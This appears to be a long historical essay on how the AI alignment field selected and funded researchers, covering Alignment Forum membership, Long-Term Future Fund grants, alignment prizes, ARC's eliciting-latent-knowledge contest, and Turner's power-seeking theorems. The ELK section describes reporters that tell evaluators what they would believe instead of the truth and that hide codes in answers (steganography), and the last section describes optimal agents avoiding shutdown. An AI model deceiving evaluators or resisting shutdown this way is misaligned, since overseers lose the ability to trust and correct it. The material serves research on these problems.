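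The new forum was also broader in scope. In a survey of 34 early users reported in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), alignment research based on machine learning scored 4.2 out of 5 for interest, just behind theoretical research at 4.4. But promoting non-members' posts still depended on a small group. At one stage only eight people, including Garrabrant and Abram Demski, could do it, although any member could promote a comment.

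In 2021 a PhD student who wasn't a member described the system in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. The student studied interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside machine-learning models, and had applied for membership three times without getting an answer. In the meantime the student and Owen Shen, who was a member, had written a review of the field that summarised 70 papers, and Shen posted it. The student was named on the post but couldn't reply to comments on it. The student got a response only because Shen knew a moderator personally.

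A moderator apologised and fixed the problem with co-authors, which was a bug. The silence after applications was closer to policy, because the moderators treated applications as information to consider when they next sent out invitations. They "basically never" invited anyone without a long record of alignment work they thought was good. The moderator compared membership to editing a journal rather than writing for one, because every member could promote other people's work.

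The moderator also said that the team had considered admitting the student but decided against it, and would first want "some additional highly-relevant papers or really great references". But the moderator admitted to a possible blind spot about this kind of research and thought the decision might look silly later. The team knew agent foundations best, and much interpretability work appeared where the moderators weren't looking, because its researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues. If admission depends on what moderators already know, they will tend to make this mistake about any newcomer whose subject is new to them.

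### What the gate protected

The moderators had good reason to gate the forum, since nearly all the researchers they consulted while planning it said they wouldn't take part in an open one. A moderator wrote that for those researchers, almost all of the site's value came from its being closed, because they could trust that whatever they opened would be worth reading. Without them, newcomers would have had no experts reading their posts. Earlier alignment forums had mostly failed because too few people visited, and sharing LessWrong's readers helped this one avoid that.

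The moderator also estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three people working full time. Offering trial memberships seemed worse than not offering them, because people who lost access at the end would feel cheated. Someone who had helped design the forum added that it is much easier to open a closed site later than to close an open one after its quality has fallen.

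The same designer said the standards were vague because nobody knew how to specify in advance who was suitable. The designers had therefore kept the bar high, which made it opaque, and had tried to make membership matter as little as possible. The designer thought this was "not working very well at all". The student agreed with having a high bar but asked for examples of records that met it, because without them membership seemed to depend on personal connections.

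They also disagreed about whether academia was any more open. The moderator pointed out that commenting on a published paper is nearly impossible, whereas anyone can comment on LessWrong. The student replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into one than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. Both were right, but about people with different backgrounds. An amateur with no university affiliation would have found LessWrong far easier, while an academic would have known how to submit a paper but not that the way into an AI safety forum was through a site about rationality.

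One member had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and was surprised to hear members described as curators. The moderator confirmed that a few members did almost all the promoting, so a newcomer's chances of being promoted depended heavily on what those few people happened to read.

In August 2021, the Alignment Forum began letting non-members submit work directly, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*. They would get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for rejections, and the work appeared on LessWrong either way. The student had suggested almost exactly this process, arguing that people who expect one sentence won't be angry to get only one. Membership stayed hard to get, even for people doing excellent alignment work professionally, and usually came only after several members were excited about someone's work. The forum openly accepted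 that it would miss some good work to keep out bad work.

By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, although the forum still had only 50 to 100 members. Most contributors must therefore have got in through promotion, so getting in was easier than the student's experience suggests. Nobody has counted the good posts that were never promoted, and doing so would require someone to decide which posts were good.

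### Grants based on conversations

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the Alignment Forum, also helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund was part of EA Funds, which pools donations from people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Some of the same people therefore influenced both whose work was read and who received grants.

The fund gave $875,150 to 21 people and organisations in April 2019, and $415,697 to 13 recipients in a second round. Its managers combined independent votes with group discussion, and the manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote up the reasons for it. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) and *August 2019* (2019) contain these write-ups. Few funders explain small grants in such detail, and Habryka wrote that he had tried to give his real reasons even when others would have been easier to defend.

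Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended five of the grants, all to independent theorists. Zhu described four of the projects as "deconfusion" research, MIRI's term. Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to study how ecosystems usually survive mutations in their species, to learn how an AI system could explore safely and cope with unfamiliar conditions. Anand Srinivasan hoped to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent. AlphaGo, for example, can represent positions on a Go board but not a plan to take over the world. David Girardo was looking for the basic concepts needed to describe layered abstractions. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was applying category theory and related mathematics to self-reference. Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics student at MIT, was studying how to model complex systems at several scales at once.

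| Recipient | Grant | Zhu's own impression | Other support in the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunapuli | $30,000 | Promising directions, informative conversations | A passage from the application, a summer at a complex-systems institute, a start-up |
| Srinivasan | $30,000 | Promising directions, informative conversations | Earlier machine-learning work at MIT, two years running an engineering team |
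| Girardo | $30,000 | Very promising directions, informative conversations | A recommendation from a MIRI researcher |
| Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | Research taste and clarity of thought | An internship offer from MIRI |
| Siegenfeld | $20,000 | Technical ability and clarity of thought | A recommendation from the same MIRI researcher |

Conversation counted as evidence in all five cases. Zhu wrote of each of the three April recipients that "I personally learn a lot about AI safety every time I talk with him". This is some evidence that they understood the subject, since it is hard to keep teaching a well-informed person something new without understanding it. But readers couldn't check it, and it doesn't explain why the research directions were promising. None of the five write-ups cited a finished piece of alignment research that readers could look up. By contrast, Alex Turner, whose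 grant Habryka recommended in April, had already published his ideas on LessWrong.

Most of the outside support came from MIRI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, recommended both Girardo and Siegenfeld. MIRI's researchers were also going to assess the work of four of the five recipients afterwards, and to give Gietelink Oldenziel regular feedback. They were well qualified, but MIRI's taste therefore influenced both the choice of several recipients and the assessment of their work. EA Funds gave no criteria for the assessments and did not say whether anyone would publish them.

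Zhu also knew some recipients well, having founded a company with Srinivasan and been friends with Siegenfeld since they were undergraduates. Another August recipient, Stag Lynn, who got $23,000 to spend a year improving his technical skills, was living with Zhu at the time of the grant. Zhu disclosed these ties, and Habryka added a second opinion on Lynn, based partly on Lynn's medals in mathematics competitions. Habryka considered such medals one of the best available predictors of progress on the central problems of AI safety. The fund did not yet have a formal policy on conflicts of interest. A manager with a conflict noted it beside the application, the other managers decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote, and any manager could veto a grant.

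In such a small field, the people who can best describe a newcomer's abilities are often the newcomer's friends, so a fund that excluded friends' judgments would have lost useful information. But unknown people without such friends had no equivalent way to show how well they thought.

The managers had little time to investigate applicants more thoroughly. Habryka was least sure about a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis for self-study, and wrote that he would have talked to Lummis further with even slightly more time. By June 2020 the fund had five managers and ran three rounds a year with roughly 50 applications each, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Daniel Dewey had spent over 100 hours on MIRI's agenda without settling its value. At $100 an hour, that much investigation would have cost a third of a $30,000 grant. For a sum this small, a fund can reasonably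 rely on conversation and references and accept that some grants will fail, as long as someone later checks which ones did.

### Recipients with no public record

After the August round, a reader noticed that most of the independent safety researchers the fund was paying had little or no online presence. The only exceptions the reader named were Turner and David Manheim. The reader thought people who wrote useful posts and comments on LessWrong were more promising to fund, and named five, including John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes and Evan Hubinger.

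Habryka answered that he was also most excited about people who took part in public discussion, but that few of them had applied. Some of the grants came about because Zhu networked a lot among people interested in alignment, which "tends to select on some slightly different things". Habryka had written in EA Funds' August report that the fund mostly had to choose from the people who applied, and that many of its grants went to projects that were the only ones of their kind on offer.

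One of the five people the reader had named offered another explanation. They had applied once, without much effort, and had no references because they knew hardly anyone in the field. They suspected that people who write online are often isolated, since someone with colleagues can get feedback by talking to them. If so, a fund that relies on references will tend to miss people whose work it could read for itself. They were also sceptical of paying unproven researchers who published nothing, because nobody else could build on what those researchers learned.

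Another commenter defended private networks, writing that most alignment researchers hardly ever posted on LessWrong and that the people one met at research retreats or at MIRI were on average better than the people posting. Even if that was true, private networks didn't help anyone who couldn't get to a retreat. One reader said the obstacles were not being invited, not being eligible and not being able to justify the cost of travel.

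The fund later supported at least one person on the reader's list. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports that a new team of managers gave Wentworth a grant and cited his existing work as a reason.

### Sempere's retrospective

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out what had become of the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient and judged the results by himself. He contacted few recipients, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without their help. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

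| Sempere's verdict | Money | Number of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Did better than expected | $178,500 | 6 |
| Did about as well as expected | $147,250 | 5 |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 3 |
| Failed | $110,000 | 3 |
| Too little information to tell | $287,900 | 6 |
| All the grants he judged | $803,650 | 23 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, although the first two rows add up to 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. The six grants with very little information matter more than that discrepancy, because the share of grants that succeeded could be anywhere from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded.

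The public table doesn't separate alignment researchers from people who made videos, ran community centres or built forecasting tools. Sempere wrote a verdict on each grant and showed the verdicts to some of the fund's managers, but didn't publish them, because a speculative and possibly wrong judgement could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. As a result, readers can't tell from the table how Kunapuli, Srinivasan or Girardo did. Gietelink Oldenziel and Siegenfeld got their grants in August 2019, after the period Sempere covered.

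A search of this kind can find public work, but it is much less reliable for establishing that there is none. When Sempere followed up on some recipients who seemed to have produced nothing, he found that a few had work that was unpublished or hard to find. A theorist who reported privately to MIRI could easily have looked like a failure, even if MIRI was very pleased with the work.

The method was also poorly suited to judging quality. One of Sempere's two published verdicts was on a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for making videos about alignment. The average audience for his videos had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors. Theoretical papers lack even a meaningful audience figure. To rate one, Sempere would have needed to know whether its definitions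 were right, which the specialists themselves disagreed about.

Sempere's most useful finding for a funder was that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to perform much better. This supports the reader who wanted the fund to back active writers. But the method probably exaggerates the difference, because a search is more likely to find later work by people who already have a public record. As Sempere observed, paying people only after they have shown what they can do also has drawbacks. It favours newcomers who can afford to work for free.

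### Later evaluations of the fund

The fund's managers did not replace Sempere's survey with a better one. One of them later agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of its past grants, and said it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results. A critic had complained that some independent researchers who received grants still had no published papers. The manager asked for a list of these researchers to compare with their private progress reports, so the fund had evidence that outsiders lacked.

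According to *Effective Altruism Funds* by Giving What We Can, which advises donors, the organisation evaluated the fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations. It was assessing the fund as a grant-maker, four years and a change of managers after the 2019 rounds, so its decision is little evidence of whether those early theorists did good work.

In August 2026 the managers stepped back and closed the fund, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They thought donors had trusted them personally to spend the money well. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with different managers. Giving What We Can decided that its 2023 conclusion did not apply to the new team and planned to evaluate the new fund once it had made enough grants to review. Meanwhile, Giving What We Can counted it in the new fund's favour that the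 old managers had chosen to give it about $1 million of their remaining money.

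## Two prize contests and their ways of judging

A prize rewards finished work, while a fund has to choose people before they have done the work. Newcomers without references can therefore compete for a prize, provided the judges can tell which entries are good. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in the 2016 review, paid for such a prize in 2017 and 2018, and its judges relied on their own opinions. In 2022 his research group ran a contest in which the judges had to answer a proposal by describing a case where it would fail.

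### The AI Alignment Prize

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017, offering $5,000 of Christiano's money for new work that advanced understanding of alignment. Entrants could submit work of any length on technical, philosophical or strategic questions, as long as they had published it online. The organisers would judge entries "subjectively", and Christiano would have the final say.

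One reader of the announcement couldn't tell what kind of writing the organisers wanted and wondered what chance a beginner would have against professionals. A professional asked whether to stay out to leave room for others, and the organisers answered that they didn't want to exclude experts. Another entrant had heard in a talk that the 2015 corrigibility paper was a good starting point for newcomers, and submitted a draft meant to stop the paper's agent from managing the news. The draft didn't win and the organisers replied by email, so other readers never learned what, if anything, was wrong with it.

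The prize ran for four rounds, and in three of them the organisers paid more than they had promised. Sempere's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists the entries and payments, but it gives the total as $50,000 when it should be $60,000.

| Round | Entries | Paid out | Average per entry | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2017 | 40 or more | $15,000 | $375 at most | Scott Garrabrant (first), Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen, Caspar Oesterheld |
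| Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | $405 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter (first), Garrabrant, Stuart Armstrong, Kosoy, Alex Zhu |
| Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 entrants | $10,000 | $833 | Kosoy (first), Alex Turner |
| Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 | Turner, and Abram Demski with Garrabrant (joint first), Ryan Carey, Wei Dai |

Fourteen people shared the 17 prizes, and few of them were newcomers. The clearest example of a newcomer is Turner, a student who wrote his first winning entry, on limiting an AI's side effects, in his spare time alongside coursework and research on molecule design. Zhu, later a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, had no affiliation at the time. A generous count of newcomers is four, including Maxwell and Mennen because they had no known employer in the field. Researchers at MIRI won at least $26,000 of the $60,000 in prize money.

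The organisers gave a sentence or two of praise for most of the winners, and their standards varied. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) liked Everitt and Hutter's paper because it was detailed and rigorous. In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) liked Kosoy's research agenda because it was more accessible than earlier writing and explained why she had chosen her problems. They praised Zhu and Turner for the discussion their posts had started. Rewarding discussion is reasonable, but newcomers have little control over it, because even a good post may go unread.

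A reader of the second round's results asked why a prize meant to encourage new work had gone to a 67-page paper that was already under way. The prize's funder replied that people doing good alignment work should have plenty of money, and that if only work prompted by the prize could win, every winner would also need a plausible story about how the prize had led to their work.

### Why people stopped entering

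Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize after the fourth round because participation had fallen each time. One organiser thought novelty had helped the early rounds and the prize offered too little money and prestige to grow. But the average payout per entry rose more than fivefold while entries fell by three-quarters. People entering the last round could count on only half of what the organisers eventually paid, but even that was far more per entry than in the first round. Too little money is therefore a poor explanation for the decline on its own, unless beginners thought their chances were much worse than average.

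One participant believed that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research entered at the start, then gave up because the winning entries looked more polished and productive than anything they could hope to write. The participant had felt this way in the second round, and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motive. Others in the discussion had the same impression. However, the figure of 30 is only the difference between the first and last rounds, and nobody surveyed the people who left.

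Kosoy reported the opposite. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, and thought that without the prize she would probably have written her winning essay much later or not at all. Garrabrant also thanked the organisers for getting him to write a post he had been putting off. Both accounts could be true, because Kosoy and Garrabrant were established researchers who already had ideas to write up, while a beginner had to come up with one first. After hearing from several entrants, one person in the discussion concluded that beginners needed small, gradual rewards, perhaps a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, more than a high-stakes contest.

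### The diamond and the camera

In 2018 Christiano also offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his own approach to alignment was doomed. Finding a flaw in a stated plan is a much clearer task than advancing a field. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's nonprofit, built its 2022 contest on the same principle.

The contest was about getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI guarding a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge which forecasts look good, and the AI searches for plans they would approve. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a screen shows the camera a picture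 of it. To forecast that picture, the predictor has to account for the screen, so the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in its calculations.

One remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions about them. People can train it on cases where they are sure what happened, but Christiano and colleagues described two very different reporters that would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

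| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind the screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can't label the hidden theft correctly, because they don't know it happened. If they label it from the video, they reward the human simulator. If they leave it out, the training data don't favor either reporter.

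### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues treated research on the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder must then either show that the breaker's world is inconsistent or make a new proposal. The breaker's world can be unlikely, but the AI in it must give a clearly wrong answer to a simple question even though its calculations contain the right one.

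Counterexamples can fail too. In *My research methodology*, Christiano recalled imagining an AI that predicted everything by simulating physics in fine detail. He then realised that no computer can simulate a scene in that detail if the computer is part of the scene. He repaired the counterexample by giving the AI a rougher model that people would still find alien.

He demanded success in every possible case because he thought a method that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is also often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice.

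In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the organisers offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived the counterexamples they had already published, and $50,000 for a sufficiently promising idea that they had not considered or one that they needed a new idea to break. An entrant could therefore win without solving the problem. The organisers also listed nine features of the hardest cases, invited "dumb questions", and offered to tell anyone who sent an outline whether it was on the right track. They were willing to pay for ideas they had already had, because one of their main aims was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

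### From random answers to hidden codes

Many entrants noticed that a direct translator's answer changes when the diamond disappears behind the screen, while a human simulator's answer stays the same. Some therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers were more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center countered with a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit what the camera shows. Its answers vary a lot with the internal state but are no more honest.

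Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that helped another AI, for instance in working out the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help much less. But a reporter could hide a code in its answers, which is called steganography. Suppose people can't check the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "no" 90% of the time. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no carries one bit of information. Honest answers to these questions carry only about 0.47 bits each, or 9.4 bits in all, because the other AI could have guessed most of them. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses its answers as a code can send 20 bits, so it may earn a higher reward.

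ARC's judges thought that such channels would essentially always exist, so proposals that a simple code could defeat got only an honourable mention. Several entrants then closed the obvious channels by restricting the wording of answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. To break these proposals, the judges had to assume that the reporter could still choose freely among many consistent stories. It might, for example, encode its message in claims about the dark side of the moon. An entrant could ban irrelevant questions like that, but the reporter could also use its answer about whether anyone had tampered with the camera, which the camera's pictures don't settle. The judges considered this freedom of choice a substantial extra assumption and awarded these proposals full prizes.

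### What the test gave entrants

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) covers 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The judges wrote that most submissions explored approaches they had also considered, and that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

ARC's staff had worked on the problem for about nine months, and outsiders who had seen its report for at most two months reached many of the same ideas. That is a poor result for anyone hoping for new ideas, but a fairly good one for the entrants. ARC didn't publish how many entrants were new to the field, and people close to the organisation also did well. In Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), the judges wrote that Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he had not been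 on ARC's board. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 and shared another $5,000, and according to *returning to arc* (2026), he is now ARC's vice-president of research.

In the results, the judges sorted about 90% of the submissions into families and gave a counterexample to each family, so most people who didn't win could check why. Some entrants had proposed penalising a reporter that changes its answers abruptly when the world has barely changed. If a thief raises the screen a little faster on each attempt, the human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "safe" once the screen goes up between two frames of video. The judges' counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest reporter would also change its answers abruptly and be penalised. An entrant could follow that reasoning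 without knowing anyone at ARC or sharing its views about AI.

Entrants could also argue back. One proposal that received an honourable mention reversed the usual procedure. Its author wanted to train a model to generate the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer, and then choose the answer that best explained the state the predictor was actually in. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

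P(answer | question, state) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(state | question, answer)

Suppose "the diamond is there" starts with a probability of 90%, but the predictor's state is 100 times more likely if the diamond is gone. The odds that the diamond is there are then 0.9 × 1 to 0.1 × 100, so the probability that it is gone rises from 10% to about 92%.

The author objected that neither random answers nor hidden codes would defeat the proposal. Christiano described a way it could fail, then realized that he had been looking at a different submission by the same person throughout the discussion. He agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than those that hidden codes could defeat. He then sketched another failure, in which the model stops relying on the human's answer once it has inferred that someone tampered with the camera, but he admitted that the sketch was not yet a formal description.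 The author replied but later withdrew the reply, and the published exchange ended without a ruling. Because Christiano described ways the proposal could fail, rather than just calling it unimpressive, its author had something specific to dispute.

### Where the judges still needed taste

A full prize was worth at least $4,000 more than an honourable mention, and which one an entry received could depend on whether the judges thought an extra assumption was substantial. The judges also admitted they didn't know whether one of their counterexamples, a reporter that compresses information by simulating human beliefs, was computationally feasible. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had asked Christiano in the comments under *My research methodology* how he decided that a story of failure was compelling enough to make him look for a different algorithm. Christiano answered that he treated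 a story as plausible until somebody showed that it wasn't, which he called a pretty low bar.

With a bar that low, a proposal can be rejected because of an imaginary system even if it would work on every system anyone is likely to build. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic machine-learning models. One reader of the contest results thought this approach excluded the most promising directions. The reader argued that choosing between the many models that fit the same data requires assumptions about their structure, and that such assumptions can't hold for every possible model.

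Computer scientists also routinely judge algorithms by their worst case, but they can describe that case completely, for example by listing every point and connection in a network on which the algorithm runs slowly. Christiano conceded that nobody can specify a story about the world so fully, and that his own problem statement was "incredibly imprecise". Entrants could check how the judges got from a counterexample to a rejection, but had to accept the judges' view of which counterexamples were fair.

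A counterexample also doesn't show how close a failed proposal came to working. The judges warned that not winning a prize wasn't "a consistent signal about the value of a proposal". They had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct mistakes. Anyone who wants to reward partial progress has to grade it somehow, as the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards did later that year. The test was also limited as a teaching tool. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* points out that ARC's published descriptions of its method give few details beyond proposing solutions and generating counterexamples. A newcomer could learn from them why an idea had failed, but much less about how to find a better one.

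### The problem in 2026

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it was so difficult. Soon after the contest, Mark Xu of ARC put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. The problem was still open in 2026, but researchers had made part of the difficulty precise.

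In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave the problem a formal definition, which they thought the field had lacked. Their main theorem covers training in which people give only correct feedback but would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. If the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. A related theorem shows that if evaluators make mistakes during training and an agent can learn to predict them, every agent that is fully capable at the training task will copy those mistakes.

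ARC told entrants in 2022 that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough, and that they would probably have to "open up the black box" and use the model's internal structure. The theorem proves that limitation for methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour, but leaves open methods that look inside. Friedl and colleagues offered no solution, and they assumed that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. Their result therefore doesn't cover the mismatch between human and machine concepts on which ARC had based all its counterexamples.

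*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes up an idea similar to one that several contestants submitted. The method trains a language model on evaluations of varying quality, then conditions it on an ideal evaluator when people use it. ARC's judges had given a counterexample to the contestants' version, in which a model could learn exactly how its trainers produced evaluations of each quality, and so behave badly when asked for a quality they could never have produced. Researchers can now look for that failure in real language models. Even if they don't find it, the method won't have met ARC's standard, which requires it to work in every possible case.

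ARC has since moved to estimating from a neural network's weights how often the network will do something, without assuming that it behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. One part of the agenda still addresses the hacked camera, by trying to detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, describes this part as "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody at ARC seems able to spell out how it would work.

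In 2026, Hilton announced another ARC contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better algorithms for estimating how random neural networks behave. Entrants can check an estimate by running the network many times, so a newcomer can tell whether an algorithm has improved without asking a judge. A more accurate estimate won't show that the method could catch a hacked camera, which depends on the part of the agenda that ARC has put off.

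## The power-seeking theorems and their author's later criticism

Alex Turner, one of the few newcomers to win money from the AI Alignment Prize, later published his power-seeking theorems at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. His theory satisfied academic reviewers as well as the alignment field's own judges, and it became a common reference for the claim that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power. Turner now sometimes fantasises about retracting the paper. He still stands by the mathematics, but he thinks the paper may mislead people about how trained AI systems will behave.

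### Betting on a student

Turner began his PhD in 2016 and at first worked on computational chemistry. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he recalls that he was ready to risk expulsion to take an AI safety internship in 2018, and that he found a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety.

Turner's first project was a way to limit an AI system's side effects. Earlier researchers had measured how much an agent changed the world. Turner instead penalised an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of randomly generated objectives. On his website, TurnTrout, he explains the idea with the example of a bomb, which matters when it ruins people's lives but which nobody would care about if it went off in an empty desert.

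In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner $30,000, which let him spend less time on teaching. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, wrote in EA Funds' report that work on side effects was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems. He deferred to other researchers who were excited about the work, and stressed that the grant endorsed only the way Turner worked. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked for feedback early, and started on open problems before finishing the recommended reading.

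By 2022 Turner was calling his side-effects method "pointless for AGI alignment", although he later said it might help language-model agents act cautiously. So Habryka's own opinion of the subject was closer to Turner's eventual view than the opinions Habryka deferred to. The bet on Turner himself looks better, since he later produced two papers that NeurIPS selected for spotlight talks and then joined Google DeepMind.

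### The smallest example

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner took up the conjecture in autumn 2019. He, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), and the finished paper was published at NeurIPS in 2021.

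Their theory is built from an environment, a reward function and a policy. An environment is a set of states, with rules for how each action leads from one state to the next. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen at one moment. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy chooses an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy would collect more total reward. Later rewards count for less in this total, because each step of delay multiplies them by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

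The smallest example is on TurnTrout. An agent can take some candy and keep it forever, or it can wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug, which it also keeps forever. Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer the candy or waiting. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it chooses whichever of the three outcomes has the highest reward. The table lists the six possible rankings, all equally likely. The last column describes a more unusual agent, discussed later.

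| Outcomes, highest reward first | Agent that goes for the best outcome | Agent that goes for the second-best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Candy, chocolate, hug | Takes the candy | Waits |
| Candy, hug, chocolate | Takes the candy | Waits |
| Chocolate, candy, hug | Waits | Takes the candy |
| Chocolate, hug, candy | Waits | Waits |
| Hug, candy, chocolate | Waits | Takes the candy |
| Hug, chocolate, candy | Waits | Waits |

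The optimal agent waits in four of the six cases because it can reach two of the three outcomes only by waiting.

An early version of the theory needed the rewards to be independent and identically distributed, as they are here. The published version replaces that assumption with a symmetry argument. If a reward function makes candy the best outcome, swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate makes waiting optimal. Every reward function that favours candy can be paired with one that favours waiting in this way, so candy is best in at most half of the possible rearrangements of the same rewards. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, and by "most reward functions" they mean most of these rearrangements.

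They define the power of a state *s* as the average value an agent could achieve from there, across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and E is the average over reward functions. In the example, the candy state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The waiting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

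The claim that optimal agents seek power is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal two times in three. The first action keeps more outcomes open, but an agent whose goal is already fixed usually has a more direct route to it.

### From Pac-Man to the off switch

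Turner and colleagues proved that more reward functions favour one action over another if the futures it opens up include a relabelled copy of the futures the other opens up, and no third action leads to any of them. They proved a similar result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game stays in one final state forever, while staying alive lets the game end up in thousands of others. So most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, including those unrelated to the game's real score.

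Designers often model shutdown in the same way, as a single state with no exit. For most reward functions, an optimal agent would therefore avoid shutdown if it could. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also acknowledges that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide some information from the agent, and that designers don't choose reward functions at random. It cautions that its results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI would seek power, but says its main conclusions should generalise. One reader who studied the theorems closely complained that the paper had not properly explained where they fail to apply, for example in states where the agent can take an action and then undo it.

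Turner and his adviser Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in a second paper, which NeurIPS accepted in 2022. They assumed instead that the agent's decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as which outcome gets which reward, redirects it from one outcome to another. The agent in the table's last column always goes for the second-best outcome, so it is far from optimal, but it also waits four times out of six, because swapping rewards redirects it just as easily and more of the outcomes are still reached by waiting. On TurnTrout, Turner writes that this paper "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents". He also used the site to name the "unholy grail" that remained, which was to extend the results to policies produced by reinforcement learning, the usual method of training by reward.

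### How people used the result

The 2021 paper's acknowledgements name 29 people, many of them alignment researchers, so it had far more expert readers than most newcomers can hope for. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later theorems on the subject extend the 2021 paper's model.

The paper was also useful for persuading people. In a comment on *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, a researcher who appears to have worked at DeepMind wrote that they had often referred colleagues there to it, especially those in reinforcement learning. For that audience, a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference than Omohundro's essay.

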